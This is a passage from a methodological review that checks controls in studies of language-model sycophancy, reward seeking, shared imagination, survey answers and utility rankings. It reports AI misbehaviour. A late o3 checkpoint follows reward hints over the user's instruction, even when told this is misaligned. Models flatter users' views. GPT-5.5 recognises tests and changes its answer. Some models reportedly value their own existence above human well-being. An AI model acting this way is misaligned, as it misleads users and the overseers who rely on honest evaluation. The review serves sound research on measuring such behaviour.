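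After the training, the models repeated the user's view on opinion questions 4.7 to 10.0% less often, depending on the model. The training data contained no opinion questions, so the effect carried over to a new kind of task. But the effect was fairly small, and a lower rate of agreement does not by itself show whether the models had begun to ignore the user's view or sometimes to reject it.

The results looked much stronger on the separate test, which used 2,500 false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, the models usually rejected these sums when the user gave no opinion but accepted them when the user endorsed them. After training, all but the smallest model almost always rejected them in both cases.

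In this test the sum is always false, and the user, if they give an opinion, always agrees with it, so the correct answer is always "disagree". A model could get a perfect score by ignoring the user, by rejecting the user's opinion, or by answering "disagree" to everything. The last two are unlikely because they would have failed on the randomised training data, but this test cannot rule them out.

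After the training, the smallest model always agreed with the false sums, more likely because it had developed a habit of answering "agree" than because it deferred to the user. On the opinion questions, it had become 8.8% less likely to repeat the user's view. Including users who disagree with the false sums would separate these explanations, because a model that follows the user would then disagree too, while one with a fixed answer would still agree. A complete test would also include true sums, with users who accept or deny them.

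### Training on the model's own cue-free answers

Consistency training uses the cue-free baseline as the target of the training. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training, researchers record the model's answer to a clean prompt and then train it to give the same answer when the prompt contains a cue. If y is the clean answer and x is a prompt with a cue, the training minimises:

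loss = −Σ log P(y | x)

The loss is summed over all the prompts with cues, so it falls as the clean answer becomes more likely in each. Activation consistency training instead matches the model's internal activity on prompts with and without cues. Neither method requires a known correct answer, so a team could use them with invented objects.

The direction of the cues still matters. Suppose the model's clean answer is "dravit". If the user praises molpens in every training prompt, the model can reach the lowest possible loss either by ignoring the user or by choosing whatever the user did not praise. Adding prompts in which the user praises dravits rules out the second strategy, because a model using it would now choose the molpen. The formula works with either set of prompts, so the team has to balance the cues itself.

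*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two methods. The bias-augmented method protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, but the two reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) later tested five models and found a large difference between the methods on some measures and almost none on others. The bias scores in the table are relative to the untrained models. On the opinion questions, 50% agreement would mean no sycophancy.

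| Training | Bias score on held-out biases | Bias score on MMLU | Agreement with the user on opinion questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| Bias-augmented consistency | 0.78 | 0.95 | 78% |
| Activation consistency | 0.04 | 0.03 | 80% |

Activation training almost eliminated the bias on MMLU, where questions have correct answers, but agreement on opinion questions fell by only 10 points. Testing only on factual questions would have greatly overestimated how well the training works for opinions. Agreement on opinion questions is still far above 50%, so the models must on average still be following users, and a general habit of rejection cannot explain the opinion results. The near-zero scores on MMLU are more ambiguous, because if the cues there always pointed to wrong answers, a model that rejects every cue could also score close to zero.

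### Verdicts by control

The table applies the verdict rule to each claim and control separately. "Not reported" means a study's main results do not include the comparison, which is different from "untested".

| Study | Claim | Control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues | The late o3 checkpoint's promise-breaking depends on what it believes the grader rewards | Opposed training arms | Survives |
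| Højmark and colleagues | The same claim | Pairs of authorities without a grader | Untested |
| Højmark and colleagues | The grader's pull on coding style grows during reinforcement learning | Pairs of authorities without a grader | Survives |
| Betley and colleagues | Models can describe the attitude to risk that they learned | Opposed training arms | Survives |
| Betley and colleagues | The same claim | Questions about other people | Shrinks, but mostly survives after extra training |
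| Betley and colleagues | The same claim, on multiple-choice questions | Option permutation | Not reported |
| Harmless reward hacks | Models learn to seek high scores | Training on examples without reward hacking | Survives on most tests |
| Harmless reward hacks | The same claim | Scoring rules that penalise the behaviour | Unresolved |
| Wei and colleagues | Instruction tuning makes PaLM agree more with users' opinions | Cue-free baseline | Survives |
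| Yao and colleagues | Post-training creates deference to a suggestion in the prompt | Comparison with the base model | Shrinks |
| Yao and colleagues | Post-training makes models give in to objections | Comparison with the base model | Survives |
| Wei and colleagues | Training with randomised opinions teaches models to ignore users' views on false sums | Reversed cue | Not reported |
| *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* | Activation training nearly eliminates the effect of cues | Opinion questions | Shrinks |

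## Which results from invented and opinion questions survive

Experiments on invented and opinion questions usually test existing models instead of fine-tuning copies. Because they usually have no opposed copies to compare, and often no base model, their conclusions depend almost entirely on the controls in the prompt.

### A hint that contradicts the instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. The user asks for an even number, but a field in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn a reward. The researchers call the share of odd answers the gaming rate.

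This test is a borderline case of a task with no correct answer. Nothing makes 4 inherently better than 3, but only answering 4 follows the user's instruction. The test therefore shows whether a cue can outweigh an instruction, which is harder than influencing a free choice between two objects.

The late checkpoint, from the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, followed the hint more often than the early one. Rewording the instructions changed the rates considerably, but the late checkpoint still followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and the released o3.

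The hint might be so conspicuous that the model treats it as an instruction. To test this, the researchers renamed the field. The model did not follow the hint when the field was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation", but it followed hints called "score" or "grade" more often as training went on. A model that followed any conspicuous hint, or simply tended to give odd numbers, would have given odd numbers under every name.

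Renaming the field doesn't distinguish between all the explanations, though. The table shows what three kinds of model would do when the user asks for an even number.

| Field in the prompt | Obeys the user | Seeks reward | Gives the kind of number the field names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Even | Even | Even |
| Reward for odd | Even | Odd | Odd |
| Cost for odd | Even | Even | Odd |
| Cost for even | Even | Odd | Even |
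| Same reward for both | Even | Even | Either |

When odd numbers carry a penalty, a model that seeks reward and a model that ignores the field both answer "even". Putting the penalty on even numbers would distinguish them and show whether the model understands the incentive or just reacts to words like "reward". The result for "evaluation" hints at a reaction to particular words, since an evaluation is not a penalty.

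The post doesn't describe a prompt without the field. This matters less than it would for dravits, because a capable model should nearly always give an even number when asked for one. The post also doesn't give a gaming rate for the reverse case, where the user asks for an odd number and the field rewards an even one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) show one example of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, where a late checkpoint answered 4. Their longer paper labels this transcript as cherry-picked, so the example shows only that the behaviour can occur in that direction. A fuller test could follow the audit in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, which keeps the question the same while removing a label, then placing it on the correct option, on a wrong option and on every option.

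Two further variations make simple explanations less likely. In one, the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, and the late checkpoint decoded the hint and followed it, which it could not have done by copying a word from the prompt. In the other, they told the model that using the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it to do so. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time, which is hard to explain as an honest attempt to work out what the user wanted.

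A low gaming rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 recognising a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and siding with the user for that reason. The released o3 had been through safety training, but one of the post's authors suspects that it often ignores the hint because it recognises an alignment test, though that author had not yet tested the idea. Because models can distrust or see through statements in a prompt, Højmark and colleagues used contrastive document training, rather than prompts, to change the models' beliefs.

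### Agreement about things that do not exist

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families to write four-option questions about made-up concepts and mark one option as correct. For example, GPT-4o asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". Other models then answered the questions in new conversations, without seeing the marked answer.

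The 8,840 questions covered 17 academic subjects. The writer produced half of them directly. For the other half, it first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept and based the question on that, but the answering model was not given the paragraph. With four options, chance is 25%. The models chose the intended answer 54% of the time on direct questions and 86% on those based on a paragraph.

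These rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models on direct questions. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the direct questions. If models refuse the strangest questions, the ones they answer may be easier to guess. Models refused almost none of the paragraph questions, so refusals cannot explain much of the 86%.

Option order cannot explain the agreement either. Models might tend to put the intended answer in a position that other models also favour, so Zhou and colleagues shuffled the options in their main experiment. Restoring the original order generally raised agreement, by about 10 points in some cases where a model answered its own direct questions, so the result would have looked somewhat stronger without shuffling.

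Option length is a more serious problem. A question writer may add detail to make the intended answer precise, and the extra length can act as a cue. On direct questions, the intended answer was only slightly more likely to be the longest option. On paragraph questions, it was the longest more than half the time for most of the models that wrote the questions.

Length alone cannot produce 86%. If the longest option is the intended one in 55% of questions, a model that gets all of those right must still get (86 − 55) ÷ 45 = 69% of the others right to reach 86% overall. But there are other cues, since some options repeat a word or part of a word from the question and others stand out by their tone. The researchers tried to guess the answers from such cues themselves, on 170 questions of each kind. They also had four open models pick the option whose text was most predictable after the question,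 without showing them the list of options.

| Method | Direct questions | Questions based on a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% |
| Most predictable text (four models) | 32–34% | 49–56% |
| Researchers guessing | 35% | 55% |
| Models choosing from the list | 54% | 86% |

On paragraph questions, the models' lead is 61 points over chance but 31 points over the researchers' guesses, which account for visible clues. On direct questions, the lead falls from 29 points to 19. The agreement remains after shuffling, but visible clues could explain part of it. The rest could come from the models having similar ideas about what an invented concept would be like, or from clues too subtle for the researchers to notice. Showing models the options without the question, as an earlier test on legal questions did, would help distinguish between these explanations.

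Zhou and colleagues also removed the options and let four GPT models answer freely, so that the models could not use the options' length or wording as cues. GPT-4o scored each answer 100 if it was close to the intended option, 50 if it was close to a wrong option, and 0 if it matched none. Average scores were well above zero. This suggests that the models produce similar answers, but it is only weak evidence that they agree on the intended one, because an answer close to a wrong option also scores 50.

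The effect did not come from instruction tuning in the two families where the researchers could check. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the tuned ones, while older models such as GPT-NeoX-20B were close to chance. A model's choice between new objects can therefore follow a pattern that it had before any fine-tuning and shares with other recent models. A team that asks a language model to write descriptions of dravits and molpens should at least make the descriptions equal in length.

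### When every option is wrong

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models questions that have correct answers, but offered two options that were both wrong. One example is 0 + 0, with the options 1 and 4. Accuracy therefore cannot explain which option a model picks.

Every prompt told the model to respond only with A or B. One version also warned that the answer might not be among the options, one added nothing, and one told the model to choose an option whether or not it was correct. The researchers measured how often the model objected or gave the true answer instead, which they call reflective judgment, and averaged the results over both orders of the options. The table gives the percentages for simple addition, along with a control in which one option was correct.

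| Model | Accuracy with a correct option | Objected: warned | Objected: no comment | Objected: told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 94.5 | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after preference training | 89.1 | 53 | 16 | 16 |
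| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 100 | 99 | 92 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 86.4 | 30 | 12 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after preference training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o could do the sums, but almost always chose a wrong answer when neither option was right, so its choice of A or B was not evidence that it believed the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same without a warning, but objected 99% of the time when a one-sentence warning gave it permission to. Its choices without the warning therefore reflected the required format rather than an inability to see the problem.

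GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked one of the two options even when the answers offered for a sum were unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple". Across the four models tested, objections became more common when the prompt no longer told them to reply with A or B. Asking models to reason step by step also made objections much more common. A choice between invented objects can be equally meaningless if the prompt allows only two replies.

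The instruction to choose regardless had an unexpected effect on some models. Llama 3.1-405B objected more than twice as often with it as without it. The instruction demands a choice but also raises the possibility that both options are wrong, and the second effect seems to have mattered more for Llama.

The researchers suggest that post-training can weaken a model's judgment, since several base models objected more often than their trained versions. Qwen2-Math-7B's objection rate fell from 99% to 16%. DeepSeekMath-7B's rate fell to 12% after instruction tuning but reached 100% after preference training, so post-training as a whole did not reduce it. Base models may also object more because they are worse at following instructions. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B gave no valid choice 95.5% of the time even when the prompt told it to choose anyway, which could reflect good judgment or a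 failure to follow the instruction.

### Allowing a neutral answer

A warning tells the model that it may object, but a neutral option gives it a direct way to do so. Suppose two models must choose between a dravit and a molpen, and both choose the dravit 55% of the time. The team then adds a third option, "no preference":

| Model | Dravit | Molpen | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent | 5.5% | 4.5% | 90% |
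| Usually willing to choose | 49.5% | 40.5% | 10% |

Both models still favour the dravit 55 to 45. The forced choice detects this slight lean, and the neutral option shows whether a model would express it when it doesn't have to choose. Reporting only the forced choice makes the models look the same.

A neutral option has biases of its own. Zhou and colleagues added a fifth option stating that the question could not be answered because the concept did not exist. When asked directly, models recognised a paragraph as fictional much more often than they chose this option on paragraph questions, so they often had the information but did not use it in the multiple-choice test. Training can also create the opposite bias, making a model choose noncommittal answers by habit. A neutral answer is therefore better evidence when its rate changes sensibly between items, for example when it is high for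 two descriptions of the same dravit and lower for two very different objects. The neutral option's position in the list also needs to vary.

### Surveys of a model's opinions

Survey questions are a common way to study which people's views a language model reflects. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this method on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover topics such as sex, health insurance and whether the person has given birth in the past year. These questions have no true answer for a language model, so the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the options with the answers people gave.

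Their 43 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. They measured how evenly each model spread its answers with normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −Σ p log p ÷ log k

Here p is the probability of each option and k is the number of options. An even split gives 1, a split of 90% to 10% gives about 0.47, and complete certainty gives 0.

People's answers split almost evenly on some questions, such as whether they are male or female, and far less evenly on others, such as whether they have given birth in the past year. Yet the entropy of a given base model's answers hardly changed from question to question. Every model was biased towards or away from the letter A, especially the smaller ones. The bias remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list.

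The researchers then averaged each model's answers over all orders of the options, or over a large sample of orders when there were too many. The base models' entropy rose to about 1 on every question, regardless of model size. Most of the apparent differences between the base models had come from the order and labels of the options.

A strong bias towards one letter can hide a model's preference between answers, making its averaged answers look close to even. Suppose a model prefers one of two answers by 1 in log-odds, and prefers the letter A by 4. It gives its preferred answer 99.3% of the time when that answer is A and 4.7% when it is B. The average is 52%, with an entropy above 0.99. Without the letter bias, the model would choose its preferred answer 73% of the time, and averaging the log-odds instead recovers this figure. Letter bias could be hiding preferences in the small models,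 but larger base models had weaker letter biases and their averaged answers were also close to even.

Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions after the adjustment, so they were not simply answering at random. But their answers were closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to people's answers, yet its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

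This undermines claims about whose opinions a model represents. A model that splits its answers evenly will be closer to a group divided 55 to 45 than to one divided 90 to 10, whatever either group believes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger sets of opinion survey questions, one of about 1,500 and the other of about 2,300. For example, Santurkar and colleagues had reported in 2023 that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. These were also the groups whose answers were closest to even.

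The result may not hold for current models. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) tests newer OLMo and Qwen models, among others, and includes versions with the options reversed, which is a weaker control than using all the orders. Recent chat models also have some preferences that reordering does not remove, such as the preference for larger numbers that Blumer and colleagues found. That preference is not an opinion, but it shows that language models do not always give near-even answers to questions without correct answers.

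### Preferences between states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that large language models have coherent systems of values. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required each model to answer A or B to show which it would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

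They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model seems to value it. In their version, each value varies around an average μ with variance σ², so the probability of preferring x to y is:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. If the formula predicts the model's choices well, the choices are close to a single ranking with some noise. The fit was better for larger models. The researchers drew their most striking conclusions from these values, including that some models value their own existence above human well-being.

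Another sign of coherence is the absence of cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Three random choices produce a cycle 25% of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Position bias cannot explain this, because a model that always chose A would look random once the researchers combined the results from both orders of the options.

The fall in cycles as models grow is weaker evidence that values emerge with size, because cycles can also become rarer when a larger model follows the same ranking more reliably. Suppose a small model and a large model rank three outcomes in the same order. If the small model prefers each outcome to the next 70% of the time, and the log-odds add up along the ranking, it will produce cycles about 15% of the time. If the large model does so 95% of the time, it will produce cycles about 0.5% of the time.

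A low rate of cycles also cannot show what the ranking is based on. If a model always chose the longer description, and no two were the same length, its choices would have no cycles and a utility function would predict them very well. The same is true of a model that preferred whichever outcome sounded more positive. Rewriting the outcomes at different lengths, with the same meaning, would test for the length preference. The forced format adds to the uncertainty, because a model may consistently choose one of two outcomes that it would call equally good if it could.

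Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenge the use of surveys to measure which culture's values a model holds. They tested three assumptions behind such work:

- **Stability:** the measured alignment belongs to the model and is not a product of how researchers designed the test.
- **Extrapolability:** alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others.
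- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture.

They conclude that current survey methods have serious limitations and need systematic robustness checks. They mainly study cultural alignment, while Mazeika and colleagues study whether a model's choices between outcomes are consistent with one another, so both papers could be right. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently within each of two question formats, but in a different order in each. Its choices would contain almost no cycles in either format, yet neither ranking would be a stable set of values.

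Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence against this possibility, since larger models were more consistent across variations of the same comparison. A stricter test would fit the utility function to answers in one format and use it to predict choices in a very different one, such as open-ended advice or a choice with a neutral option. If the predictions were accurate, attributing the ranking to the question design would be much harder.

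### Verdicts for each result

| Study | Claim | Control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* | The late o3 checkpoint follows reward hints over instructions more than the early one | Renamed field | Survives |
| The same | The same claim | Reworded instructions | Survives |
| The same | The same claim | Cue-free baseline | Not reported |
| The same | The same claim | Reversed cue | Not reported, apart from one selected transcript |
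| Zhou and colleagues | Models agree above chance about invented concepts | Option permutation | Survives |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same claim | Guessing from length and other visible clues | Shrinks |
| Góral and colleagues | Models choose an option even when both are wrong | Warning that the answer may be missing | Survives for GPT-4o, fails for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Góral and colleagues | Post-training makes models accept wrong options | Comparison with the base model | Survives for Qwen2-Math-7B, fails for DeepSeekMath-7B |
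| Earlier work tested by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Survey answers show whose opinions a model represents | Option permutation | Fails for base models, unresolved for newer chat models |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Large models rank outcomes consistently | Option permutation | Survives |
| Mazeika and colleagues | The same claim | Neutral answer allowed | Not reported |
| Mazeika and colleagues | The ranking reflects stable values | Different question formats | Unresolved |
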